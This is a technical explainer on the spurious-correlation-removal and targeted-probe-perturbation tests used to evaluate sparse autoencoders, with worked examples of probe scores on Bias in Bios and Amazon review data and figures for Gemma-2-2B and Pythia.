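Ablating latents does not remove information in the reconstruction error. Step 4 adds the error back unchanged, so even if the tester deleted every latent, the probe would still receive $\varepsilon_t$ plus a constant. How much of a given concept the error holds has to be measured, but errors do carry information that models use. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, note that current SAEs do not fully explain model performance and study the variance they leave out. *What is the functional role of SAE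 errors?* uses Gemma Scope SAEs to study Gemma-2-2B, including a circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Removing the errors from that circuit completely destroyed the model's performance. Restoring a narrow group of latents in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it, so the SAEs did represent the necessary information, though not everywhere in the model.

Keeping the error in place is a sensible choice for SCR and TPP. If an SAE fails to capture part of a concept, that part remains available to the probe and lowers the score, as it should in a test of completeness. But a low score may then mean either that the concept is spread over many latents or that the SAE missed it, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

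The second way involves directions that the probe ignores. Suppose that nurses' biographies have higher values than others along two perpendicular directions, and that a probe uses only the first. Deleting the latent for the first direction disables the probe completely, yet a new probe trained on the second could be just as accurate as the old one. The attribution score does not detect this problem, because latents along the second direction don't overlap with the probe and so score zero. Increasing N would not help either, because a score of zero gives no basis for selecting them.

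LEACE's condition for erasure, that all classes have the same average vector, makes the gap precise. After an ablation, the difference between the two class averages is

$$\delta = (\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}) - \sum_{i \in A} (\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-})\, d_i,$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the averages of the original activations. LEACE guarantees that the difference is zero in every direction. SCR and TPP depend on the activations only along the directions of a few fixed probes. The many rounds of retraining that Ravfogel and colleagues needed show how large the difference can be in practice. A tester who wanted to know whether an ablation had erased a concept would likewise have to train a new probe for it on the ablated activations. SCR and TPP do not include this step.

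The third way is a side effect of the probe's threshold. For example, a nurse probe might have an average output of 1.5 on nurses and −1.5 on everyone else, with individual biographies staying close to these averages. If one latent has an overlap of 0.5 with the probe and a mean activation of 4 on nurses and 1 on everyone else, zeroing it lowers the nurses' average output by 2.0 and everyone else's by 0.5.

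| | Nurses | Others | Gap | Accuracy on equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Latent set to zero | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Latent set to its overall mean of 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 100% |

Setting the latent to zero makes every output negative, so the probe never predicts "nurse" and its accuracy falls to chance. But half of the gap remains, and moving the threshold from 0 to −1.25 would restore perfect accuracy. Setting the latent to its overall mean (last row) also makes it constant, so this removes exactly the same information as zeroing it, but the probe's accuracy doesn't fall at all.

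The example is artificial, since real outputs vary within each group. Still, zeroing shifts a probe's average output whenever the average contributions of the deleted latents don't sum to zero, and the offset $c$ stays fixed. Part of any change in accuracy can therefore come from this shift.

### Partial suppression

Zeroing a latent removes its activation on every text, including texts about other concepts that also activate it. Some researchers instead reduce an activation only to the extent that it seems to belong to the target concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. Its main measure has the same form as the TPP score but uses the language model's own predictions rather than those of separate probes.

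They observed that a latent may fire for several concepts but at different strengths. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), uses this. For an activation value $h$, it estimates the probability that the value came from the target concept, assuming that all concepts are equally likely beforehand:

$$\pi(h) = \frac{f_{\text{target}}(h)}{\sum_m f_m(h)}, \qquad \tilde h = (1 - \pi(h))\,h$$

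Here $f_m$ is the distribution of the latent's activation on texts about concept $m$. If an activation of 100 has a 90% probability of coming from the target concept, APP reduces it to 10. It does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the latent's mean for the target concept, because the estimates there are unreliable.

The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93. AURA, an older method, scales down each latent by a single factor based on how well the latent distinguishes the target concept. Full masking sets highly active latents to zero. Range masking suppresses them only when their values are typical of the target concept, and adaptive dampening reduces such values by an amount that depends on their distance from the concept's mean.

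| Method | Part of speech | News topic | Emotion | DBpedia category | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.302 | 0.601 | 0.231 | 0.399 | 0.507 |
| AURA | 0.406 | 0.577 | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.519 |
| Range masking | 0.052 | 0.587 | 0.146 | 0.252 | 0.497 |
| Adaptive dampening | 0.095 | 0.592 | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.494 |
| Full masking | 0 | 0.602 | 0.120 | 0.275 | 0.382 |

Across all the SAEs tested, full masking was the worst of the five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons of accuracy and confidence. It also did the most harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

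These results do not apply directly to SCR and TPP, because the methods also differ in how they choose latents. Full masking picks latents that are highly active on the target concept, even if they are equally active on other concepts. In a 16,000-latent SAE, Fereidouni and colleagues found that about 18% of the most active latents were common to all four part-of-speech categories, and deleting those harms every category. The attribution score would rank many such latents low, because their mean activation hardly differs between concepts. Range masking and adaptive dampening also choose highly active latents, and full masking beat both on two of the five datasets in the table. Much of the advantage of APP and AURA may therefore come from taking the other concepts into account, which is also how Fereidouni and colleagues explain it.

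Zeroing still has a drawback in TPP that a better ranking cannot fix. A latent that fires strongly on biographies of dentists and weakly on those of accountants could have a high attribution score for "dentist". Deleting it would also harm the accountant probe and lower the TPP score, even though the strength of its activation distinguishes the two professions. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tester wants from an SAE. The SAE deserves the lower score under the definition of isolation, but the same latent may be good enough for someone who wants to suppress one concept in a running model and can use a method such as APP.

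## Running spurious-correlation removal

For professors and nurses, an SCR run has eight steps:

1. Collect biographies of professors and nurses, each with a profession label and a gender label.
2. Build a biased set of male professors and female nurses only, and a balanced set with all four combinations in equal numbers.
3. Train the biased probe on the biased set.
4. Train the oracle probe to predict profession from data in which gender and profession are independent.
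5. Train a third probe to predict gender, and rank the SAE's latents by their absolute attribution scores for it.
6. Measure the biased probe's profession accuracy on held-out balanced biographies.
7. Zero the top N latents and measure the same probe's accuracy again.
8. Compute the share of the gap to the oracle that the ablation closed.

The tester repeats the last two steps for each value of N, runs the whole procedure on several pairs of classes, and averages the scores. SAEBench's public code package, *SAE Bench*, can run the test on any SAE with functions for encoding and decoding activations.

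### Class pairs

The test uses two datasets. The two attributes are profession and gender in Bias in Bios, and product category and sentiment in a collection of Amazon reviews. A biased set of reviews might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs.

| Dataset | Pairs evaluated in 2024 | Pairs added in SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | architect / journalist; professor / nurse | attorney / teacher; surgeon / psychologist |
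| Amazon reviews | pet supplies / office products; software / electronics; books / CDs and vinyl | industrial and scientific / toys and games |

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues ran the Amazon pairs only on Gemma-2-2B, because probes on the small Pythia-70M identified the product category poorly. They averaged over several pairs so that the score would depend less on any one choice of classes.

The choice of dataset still affects the score. For one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin obtained an average SCR score of 0.287 at N = 10 on all eight pairs, but only 0.208 on the four Bias in Bios pairs. If all eight pairs count equally, the Amazon pairs must have averaged about 0.37. A score from one dataset therefore can't be compared with a score from both.

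### Probe settings

| Setting | 2024 paper | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Test texts | – | 1,000 |
| Tokens per text | 128 | 128 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes through the training data | 5 | 20 |
| L1 penalty on the probe's weights | – | 0.001 |

Comparing an SAE with published SAEBench scores requires the settings in the right-hand column. The two versions differ more than they may appear to in the table. With 4,000 texts in batches of 16, each pass makes 250 updates to the probe's weights, so a SAEBench probe gets 5,000 updates, compared with 1,250 for a 2024 probe. The L1 penalty pushes small weights to zero. Chanin calls the penalty and the batch size "load-bearing" for the SCR score.

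### The score

Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the wanted attribute before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the oracle probe's accuracy. All three come from balanced data. A score of 0 means that the ablation did not improve the probe, and a score of 1 means that the biased probe now does as well as the oracle.

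In the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia, the biased probe's accuracy was about 30 points below the oracle's, and deleting all 55 irrelevant latents would give a score of 0.85. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleting only the ten of these from the token-embedding SAE raised accuracy to 85.6%, a score of 0.75.

The score can also be negative. In the Gemma version of that experiment, deleting the neurons most involved in gender made the probe worse, which amounts to a score of about −0.10. The score can exceed 1 if the biased probe does better than the oracle after the ablation.

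### Four groups of biographies

To see what the score rewards, suppose the biased probe's output is the sum of a profession term, which is 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, and a gender term, which is 1.2 for men and −1.2 for women. A positive total means "professor", or "male" when the tester scores the answers against gender.

| Gender signal | Male professors | Female professors | Male nurses | Female nurses | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
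|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (±1.2) | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 50% | 100% |
| Half removed (±0.6) | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 100% | 50% |
| Wholly removed | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 100% | 50% |

This probe makes no mistakes on its training data, which contains only male professors and female nurses. On the balanced set, it misclassifies every female professor and every male nurse, because the gender part is slightly larger than the profession part.

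In each row, the two accuracies average 75%. Karvonen and colleagues point out that no biased probe can exceed this average. On male professors and female nurses, who make up half of the balanced set, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender, so this half can add up to 50 points to each accuracy. On the other half, every answer is right about one attribute and wrong about the other, so this half adds 50 points in total across the two accuracies. The two accuracies can therefore sum to at most 150 points, or an average of 75%. This limit also applies after an ablation, so a probe can reach 100% on profession only if its gender accuracy falls to 50%.

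In this example, removing anything more than a sixth of the gender part gives a perfect score. Once the gender part falls below 1, profession decides every answer, and further removal has no effect on accuracy. A full SCR score therefore doesn't prove that the ablation removed the unwanted attribute completely.

The jump is this abrupt only because every biography in a group has the same output. Suppose instead that the outputs in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the oracle probe performs as well as the biased probe does without gender.

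| Gender signal | Profession accuracy | SCR score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.2% | 0 |
| Half removed | 89.4% | 0.73 |
| Wholly removed | 97.7% | 1 |

Accuracy now rises gradually, but removing half of the signal still gives almost three quarters of the full score. The first half of the removal moves most female professors and male nurses across the threshold, and the second half corrects only those near it. So an SCR score of 0.73 does not mean that the SAE's top latents hold 73% of the concept.

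### When one latent carries both attributes

So far, the tester could remove gender without affecting profession. Now suppose the SAE has a latent that fires only on biographies of female nurses and contributes the whole −2.2 to the probe's output. The general latents for women and for nurses don't fire on these biographies, so this is a case of feature absorption. The general latent for women still contributes −1.2 on female professors, and a latent for men contributes 1.2 on all men.

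| Latents set to zero | Male professors | Female professors | Male nurses | Female nurses | Profession accuracy | SCR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 50% | 0 |
| "Female nurse" | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 37.5% | −0.25 |
| "Men" and "women" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2.2 | 100% | 1 |
| "Men" and "female nurse" | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 87.5% | 0.75 |

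An output of 0 favors neither class, so it counts as 50% accuracy for that group in the table. Deleting only the combined latent lowers the probe's accuracy, because it removes the evidence that these women are nurses and doesn't improve accuracy on any other group. Deleting all three latents removes gender from every biography but leaves the probe at chance on a quarter of them, so poor isolation lowers the SCR score from 1 to 0.75.

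The size of the penalty depends on the ranking. Suppose the gender probe scores each latent only on its gender part. The latent for men then ranks highest, because it fires on all men. The latents for women and for female nurses tie for second place, since each carries the gender signal for half of the women. With N = 3, the score is 0.75. With N = 2, it is either 1 or 0.25, depending on how the tester breaks the tie.

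The row with a perfect score is also misleading because that ablation leaves the combined latent untouched, so female nurses keep their full gender signal. Their gender and profession push the probe toward the same answer, so the leftover signal causes no errors. The SCR score reflects an unwanted attribute only where it makes the probe give wrong answers.

### Why the biased probe must use both attributes

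An SCR run is informative only if the biased probe relies on both attributes. If the probe relies almost entirely on gender, even a perfect SAE cannot get a good score, because the ablation removes nearly everything the probe uses. Suppose that in the example with a spread of 0.5, profession adds only ±0.1 instead of ±1. Profession accuracy starts at 50.5%, and removing all of the gender signal raises it only to 57.9%. With the oracle still at 97.7%, the score is 0.16. SHIFT avoids this problem by retraining the probe, which SCR does not do.

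A probe that relies almost entirely on profession causes the opposite problem, because it has little bias to remove. If its accuracy starts at 93% and the oracle reaches 95%, the denominator is only two points, and a one-point change in accuracy changes the score by 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose class pairs for which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate on both attributes. Given the 75% ceiling, neither accuracy can then exceed 90%. Their example of a probe that is too skewed has 50% accuracy on one attribute and 95% on the other. They write that deleting latents for the stronger attribute can do little to improve accuracy on the weaker one.

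That isn't always true. The probe in the four-group example started at 50% accuracy on profession and 100% on gender, yet it had learned nearly as much about profession as about gender, and the ablation raised its profession accuracy to 100%. A probe that had learned nothing about profession would start with the same accuracies, but ablating gender latents would not raise its profession accuracy. The 60% rule excludes both probes, so it may reject some usable pairs, but it also excludes pairs on which every SAE would fail.

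The mix of attributes also depends on how the tester trains the probe. When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-2B with a large batch size, gender accuracy stayed below 55%, so the probes had hardly learned gender. Smaller batches gave a more even mix, which allowed larger improvements and made the SAEs easier to tell apart. A high learning rate made the strength and direction of the bias vary.

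Batch size may matter because it changes the number of updates. Five passes through 4,000 texts give 1,250 updates with batches of 16 but about 80 with batches of 256. With few updates, a probe may learn mainly the attribute that is easiest to read from the activations, because training ends before it makes much use of the other. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, SAEBench's longer training would also change how much the probe relies on each attribute, and its L1 penalty could counteract that change by removing weak cues.

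Two testers who train their probes differently can get different scores for the same SAE, even if they delete the same latents. Chanin found that batch size also affects how closely SCR follows the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data.

### The reversal on Gemma

The natural way to run the test is to remove gender to improve profession classification. Karvonen and colleagues did this on Pythia-70M because the biased probes relied mostly on gender. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mostly on profession, so removing gender would have changed their accuracy very little. The researchers therefore removed profession to improve gender classification.

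They reported the biased probes' accuracies on balanced data before the ablation and the best accuracies that any of their SAEs achieved after it.

| Model | Pair | Attribute removed | Wanted attribute, before → after | Removed attribute, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | professor / nurse | gender | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.77 → 0.52 |
| Pythia-70M | architect / journalist | gender | 0.63 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.53 |
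| Gemma-2-2B | professor / nurse | profession | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | architect / journalist | profession | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 |

Before the ablation, the two accuracies add up to 1.49 or 1.50 in every row, so all four probes were within a point of the 75% ceiling. Nearly all their errors came from the half of the biographies where the two attributes conflict.

Accuracy on the wanted attribute rose by 19 to 25 points. Karvonen and colleagues did not list oracle accuracies next to these figures, but because an oracle cannot exceed 100%, the best SAEs must have scored at least 0.68, 0.68, 0.53 and 0.81, in the order of the table. These scores show what one well-chosen SAE can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how a typical one performs. Picking the best of many results also favours SAEs that did well partly by luck.

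Accuracy on the removed attribute measures how much of it the ablation removed. On Pythia, gender accuracy fell to 52% and 53%, close to chance. On Gemma, profession accuracy fell to 55% for architects and journalists, but was still 65% for professors and nurses. If both accuracies in that row come from the same SAE, the probe classified gender correctly for about 68% of the female professors and male nurses, up from 28% before the ablation. It still misclassified nearly a third of them because some profession signal remained.

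There are at least two possible reasons for this. Profession may be harder to delete than gender because many different words in a biography indicate it (hospital, patients, ward), whereas pronouns and first names carry much of the information about gender. But the two experiments also used different models and SAEs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concept. A higher score on Pythia than on Gemma would not show that the Pythia SAEs are better either, because the tester deleted a different attribute in each case.

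Karvonen and colleagues say that the direction of the bias varies with the language model. Other experiments suggest that the model is not the only factor. Marks and colleagues' biased probe for professors and nurses leaned towards gender on the same model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained it at layer 22, while the main Gemma results in the 2024 SCR paper come from SAEs at layer 19.

Two probes on the same model can start out biased in the same direction but by very different amounts. On Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues' probe was about 25 points more accurate on gender than on profession, while the difference in the table is only five points. A tester who changes the layer or the training settings should measure the direction of the bias again.

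### Which direction SAEBench uses

Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench paper names gender as the spurious attribute for Bias in Bios and sentiment for the Amazon reviews. Taken literally, this means the tester always deletes gender or sentiment latents and measures accuracy on profession or product category. Chanin also describes the test with profession as the target and gender as the spurious attribute.

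Both the paper and the release post by Karvonen and colleagues describe the method more loosely, as selecting latents for one attribute, "e.g." gender, to improve accuracy on the other. Neither gives a rule for when to reverse the roles, although reversing them was necessary for Gemma-2-2B in the earlier work.

The 2024 figures show how much the choice could matter. For professors and nurses on Gemma, profession accuracy started at 86% in the test that removes gender. If the oracle reached 95%, as in Marks and colleagues' experiment, there would be only nine points to recover, so each point of accuracy would change the score by 0.11. In the reversed direction, gender accuracy started at 64%. The same oracle level would leave 31 points to recover, so each would change the score by only 0.03.

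These figures may not apply to SAEBench, which uses layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for its own SAEs and trains the probes for longer and with a penalty. But the balanced set has labels for both attributes, so a tester can check which one the biased probe favors before any ablation, with almost no extra work, by scoring its answers against each set of labels. A published SCR score is much easier to interpret if the researchers report those two accuracies, the oracle's accuracy, and the attribute they removed for each pair.

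## Running targeted probe perturbation

SCR requires two labels for every text and enough texts with each combination of labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that this made the test hard to extend to more kinds of concepts, so they added TPP, which needs only one label per text. TPP works with any dataset that assigns each text to exactly one of several classes, such as professions, product categories or news topics. It doesn't require a biased dataset or an oracle probe.

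### The procedure

On a dataset with five classes, a TPP run has seven steps:

1. For each class, collect texts from that class and a random mix of texts from the others.
2. Train one linear probe per class to tell the class from the mix.
3. Measure each probe's accuracy on held-out texts.
4. For each class, rank the SAE's latents by their signed attribution scores for that class's probe, and keep the top N.
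5. Zero the latents kept for one class and measure the accuracy of all five probes, each on its own test texts.
6. Repeat step 5 for the other four sets of latents.
7. Subtract the average drop in the other classes' probes from the average drop in the probes whose own latents were zeroed.

Pairing each of the five latent sets with each of the five probes gives 25 accuracies for each value of N. A drop in accuracy is intended damage in the five pairs where the latents and the probe belong to the same class, and unintended damage in the other 20.

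The probe settings in SAEBench are the same as for SCR, and so are the datasets, but the classes differ.

| Dataset | TPP classes in SAEBench |
|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, filmmaker |
| Amazon reviews | electronics; cell phones and accessories; musical instruments; toys and games; industrial and scientific |

Chanin describes the default setup as a group of four professions, which matches the groups of four features in his version for artificial data. However, published SAEBench results have five classes per dataset. One example is the results file on Hugging Face for a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

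The same code runs SCR and TPP, and the `perform_scr` setting switches between them. The settings in a TPP results file still include SCR's class pairs, such as professor and nurse, which don't affect the TPP score. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* recommends using the code's `stable_paper_version` branch, which fixes the version of every dependency, to reproduce the published numbers.

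### The formula and its versions

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the tester zeroes the latents for class $i$. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues print the score as

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_{i,j} - A_j).$$

The sign is the wrong way round. When accuracy drops, $A_{i,j} - A_j$ is negative, so an SAE that isolates concepts well would get a negative score. The published results count drops as positive. With $D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$ and $m$ classes, the formula actually in use is

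$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i D_{i,i} - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} D_{i,j}.$$

A dataset's score is its average intended damage minus its average unintended damage, as Chanin describes and the results for the layer 21 SAE confirm. At N = 2, the intended drops for the five professions are 0.250, 0.110, 0.156, 0.053 and 0.017. They average 0.117, the intended damage reported for the dataset. Subtracting the unintended damage of 0.025 gives the reported score of 0.092. The overall score is the average of the two datasets' scores.

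The 2024 paper has the same sign problem and also prints maxima instead of averages. An invented three-class example shows how much this matters. Each number is a drop in accuracy.

| Latents set to zero | Dentist probe | Attorney probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Attorney | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Filmmaker | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The intended drops, on the diagonal, average 0.20. The six unintended drops average 0.03. The three ways of computing the score give:

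| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, drops positive (SAEBench results) | 0.20 − 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Maxima, drops positive | 0.30 − 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Maxima, exactly as printed in 2024 | −0.10 − 0.00 | −0.10 |

The last row is negative because the printed formula takes the maximum of several negative numbers. That maximum is the number closest to zero, so the formula selects the smallest drops.

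Even with the sign corrected, maxima are a poor summary. If the filmmaker latents had no effect on the filmmaker probe, the score calculated from maxima would still be 0.22, while the score calculated from averages would fall to about 0.14. It is unclear which version produced the scores in the 2024 paper, so comparing them with SAEBench scores is risky.

### Intended and unintended damage

Two SAEs can have the same TPP score for opposite reasons. Suppose both score 0.03:

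| | Intended damage | Unintended damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| SAE B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

In SAE A, deleting the top latents strongly affects the target probe, but it affects the other probes almost as much. The concepts are entangled, which is a failure of isolation. In SAE B, deleting the top latents barely affects the target probe and leaves the others unchanged. Those latents contain too little of the concept, which is a failure of completeness. Deleting more latents might help with SAE B, but with SAE A it would probably do more damage to the other probes.

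Real SAEs show milder versions of this. The figures below are for N = 2 and come from two more such files, Hugging Face's layer 12 and layer 24 results.

| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Intended damage | Unintended damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.141 | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| Layer 24 | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.093 |

The two SAEs' scores agree to three decimal places, but unintended damage is about a third of intended damage at layer 12 and only 15% at layer 24. Someone who needs to avoid side effects would prefer the layer 24 SAE, but couldn't tell that from the score alone.

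The same can happen within one SAE when N changes. These are the layer 21 SAE's results on the two datasets:

| N | Bios: intended | Bios: unintended | Bios: score | Amazon: intended | Amazon: unintended | Amazon: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.386 | 0.122 | 0.264 | 0.169 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| 20 | 0.436 | 0.204 | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.035 | 0.196 |
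| 100 | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.150 | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.336 |
| 500 | 0.466 | 0.376 | 0.090 | 0.435 | 0.096 | 0.339 |

On the biographies, the score is about 0.09 at both N = 2 and N = 500, even though the probes still work fairly well when only two latents are deleted. After 500 are deleted, the intended probes have lost nearly all the accuracy they could lose, and the others have lost about four fifths as much. Averaging the datasets hides even more, because the fall on biographies almost exactly cancels the rise on reviews between N = 20 and N = 500, leaving the overall score at 0.214 for both.

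Researchers should therefore report intended and unintended damage separately, next to the score. SAEBench already outputs all three numbers for every N, overall, for each dataset and for each class. The names of the two damage values end in `intended_diff_only` and `unintended_diff_only`.

Intended damage also varies by class, from 0.060 to 0.405 across the five product categories at N = 20. For one category, deleting the top two latents made the target probe one point more accurate, which counts as a negative drop. SAEBench averages unintended damage over the four other probes, so its output does not show which probe lost accuracy. In the three-class example, deleting the attorney latents lowers the filmmaker probe's accuracy by 0.08, almost as much as the 0.10 it loses when the filmmaker latents are deleted. Finding such pairs requires saving the full table of drops.

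### The scale of the score

An SCR score is the fraction of a gap that the ablation closed, so a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. A TPP score is a plain difference in accuracy, and its practical maximum is about 0.5.

The results for the layer 21 SAE show why. For one profession (the dentist, if the file numbers the classes in the order listed above), the intended drop is exactly 0.492 at N = 20, 50, 100 and 500. This is probably because half of the test texts belong to the target class and the probe gives the same answer to every text once its top 20 latents are deleted. Its accuracy would then have fallen from 99.2% to 50% and would not fall further. After that, deleting more latents can only add unintended damage, which for this class rose from 0.233 at N = 20 to 0.353 at N = 500.

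A TPP score of 0.25 could therefore mean that the target probe's accuracy fell halfway to chance while the other probes' accuracy didn't change, or that the target probe's accuracy fell all the way to chance while the others' fell halfway. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the concept was isolated.

The maximum TPP score also depends on the probes' initial accuracy, which makes comparisons between language models unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the random model got higher TPP scores, even though that model had learned nothing about language. The researchers caution against treating this as evidence of a bad test, because TPP measures changes within one model and the random model's probes started from a much lower accuracy.

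That is a good reason not to compare the scores, but it doesn't explain why the random model scored higher. Probes on the activations in SAEBench's sparse probing test were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. If the TPP probes started from similar levels, those on the random model could lose only 34 points before reaching chance, compared with 44 for those on the trained model. The random model may have scored higher because a weak probe's outputs lie closer to its threshold, so a small change flips more answers. On SCR, the SAEs from the trained model did significantly better.

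### What the choice of classes does

Karvonen and colleagues designed TPP for small groups of related classes. Whether two classes are related affects both which latents the tester deletes and which probes lose accuracy as a result.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for health care with a mean activation of 4 on biographies from any health profession and 0 on all others. The target class is "dentist", and the other four classes appear equally often in the mix.

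| Other four classes | Mean activation on the mix | Difference from dentists | Effect of deleting the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant, architect, attorney, filmmaker | 0 | 4 | Harms only the dentist probe |
| accountant, architect, attorney, surgeon | 1 | 3 | Harms the dentist and surgeon probes |
| surgeon, nurse, physician, psychologist | 4 | 0 | None, because the latent scores zero and isn't selected |

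With unrelated classes (first row), the SAE can get an excellent score for "dentist" without having a latent for dentistry, because the health latent is enough when no other class uses it. With one related class, the health latent still ranks high, but ablating it causes unintended damage. If all the classes are health professions, the health latent doesn't distinguish them, and only narrower latents, such as one for teeth, can separate dentists from the rest. A group of closely related classes is therefore a harder and more informative test of isolation.

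SAEBench's five professions are accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. A high score for "dentist" shows that the deleted latents distinguish dentists from the other four. It doesn't show whether they would also distinguish dentists from surgeons, because surgeons aren't among the classes.

It is hard to judge by intuition which groups will be difficult. Cell phones and electronics look more alike than any two of the five professions, yet the layer 21 SAE did worse on the professions. Because the ablation did much less intended damage on reviews at equal N, a fairer comparison uses N = 20 on biographies and N = 500 on reviews, where the intended damage is almost identical (0.436 and 0.435). At those settings, the unintended damage is 0.204 on biographies and 0.096 on reviews. This is only one SAE, so the pattern may not hold for others.

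### Probes that depend on each other

Each text has exactly one class, so evidence for one class is evidence against the others. This makes the probes depend on each other for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

TPP needs at least three classes. With only two, the probe for class 2 has the same task as the probe for class 1 with the labels swapped, so its ideal weights are the same with every sign reversed. Both factors in the attribution score, $d_i \cdot p$ and the difference in mean activation, also change sign, so their product stays the same. The tester therefore deletes the same latents for both classes, the two probes lose the same accuracy, and the TPP score is zero however good the SAE is.

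With five classes the effect is weaker but still present. Consider a clean attorney latent that has a mean activation of 4 on attorneys and 0 on everyone else. The dentist probe may have learned that this latent counts against "dentist", with an overlap of −0.3. The latent's mean activation is 0 on dentists and 1 on the mix, so its attribution score for "dentist" is

$$(-0.3) \times (0 - 1) = 0.3.$$

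The score is positive, so the latent can end up in the dentist's ablation set. Ablating it then removes the attorney probe's best evidence, which counts as unintended damage even though the latent represents only one profession. The risk grows with N, because the tester starts selecting such latents once the target's own strong latents run out. Adding classes reduces the risk, because each class then makes up a smaller part of the mix.

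Suppose every deleted latent fires only on biographies of dentists. Deleting these latents can then change the attorney probe's output only on those biographies. If half of the attorney probe's test texts are about attorneys and the other half are split evenly among four professions, including dentists, then dentists make up an eighth of the total. The attorney probe's accuracy can therefore fall by at most 0.125, and the same limit applies to the other non-dentist probes. A larger drop would mean that some of the deleted latents are also active on other classes.

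For the layer 21 SAE, unintended damage on reviews stays below this limit at every N, so the calculation does not show whether the deleted latents are also active on other classes. On biographies, the damage is 0.122 at N = 10, just under the limit, but 0.204 at N = 20, so some of the latents deleted at N = 20 must also be active on other professions. These could be latents that several professions share or clean latents for the wrong profession, and the score penalizes both equally.

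### What TPP and SCR each reward

An SAE scores well on both tests when it concentrates a concept in a few latents. SCR tests whether the tester can separate two attributes of the same text, such as a nurse's gender and profession, while TPP tests whether the tester can separate alternatives within one attribute, such as dentist and attorney.

An SAE can do well on TPP and badly on SCR. Suppose it has a separate latent for each combination of gender and profession, such as female nurses or male dentists, but no general latents for gender or profession. In TPP, deleting both nurse latents makes the nurse probe fail and leaves the other professions' latents in place, so the score is high. In SCR, deleting the latents that encode gender also deletes the evidence for profession, as with the "female nurse" latent in the previous section, so the score is poor.

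Conversely, an SAE scores high on SCR and low on TPP if it has clean latents for men and women but uses the same few latents, in different proportions, for all professions. Deleting the gender latents removes gender perfectly, but deleting the top latents for one profession also harms the probes for the others.

The tests also differ in the change they look for:

| | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Two per text, in every combination | One per text |
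| Desired effect of the ablation | A biased probe becomes more accurate | One probe becomes less accurate and the others don't change |
| Practical maximum | About 1 | About 0.5 |
| Main way to lose points | Bias remains, or evidence for the wanted attribute is lost | The target probe still works, or other probes fail |

An intended accuracy drop in TPP is weaker evidence of removal than a comparable improvement in SCR, because it is easier to break a probe than to improve one. As the earlier nurse example showed, zeroing a latent can shift a probe's outputs enough to reduce its accuracy to chance while half of the gap remains. TPP would count that as the largest possible intended drop. In SCR, a shift that makes the probe favour one profession usually lowers its accuracy on the balanced set, so it counts against the SAE.

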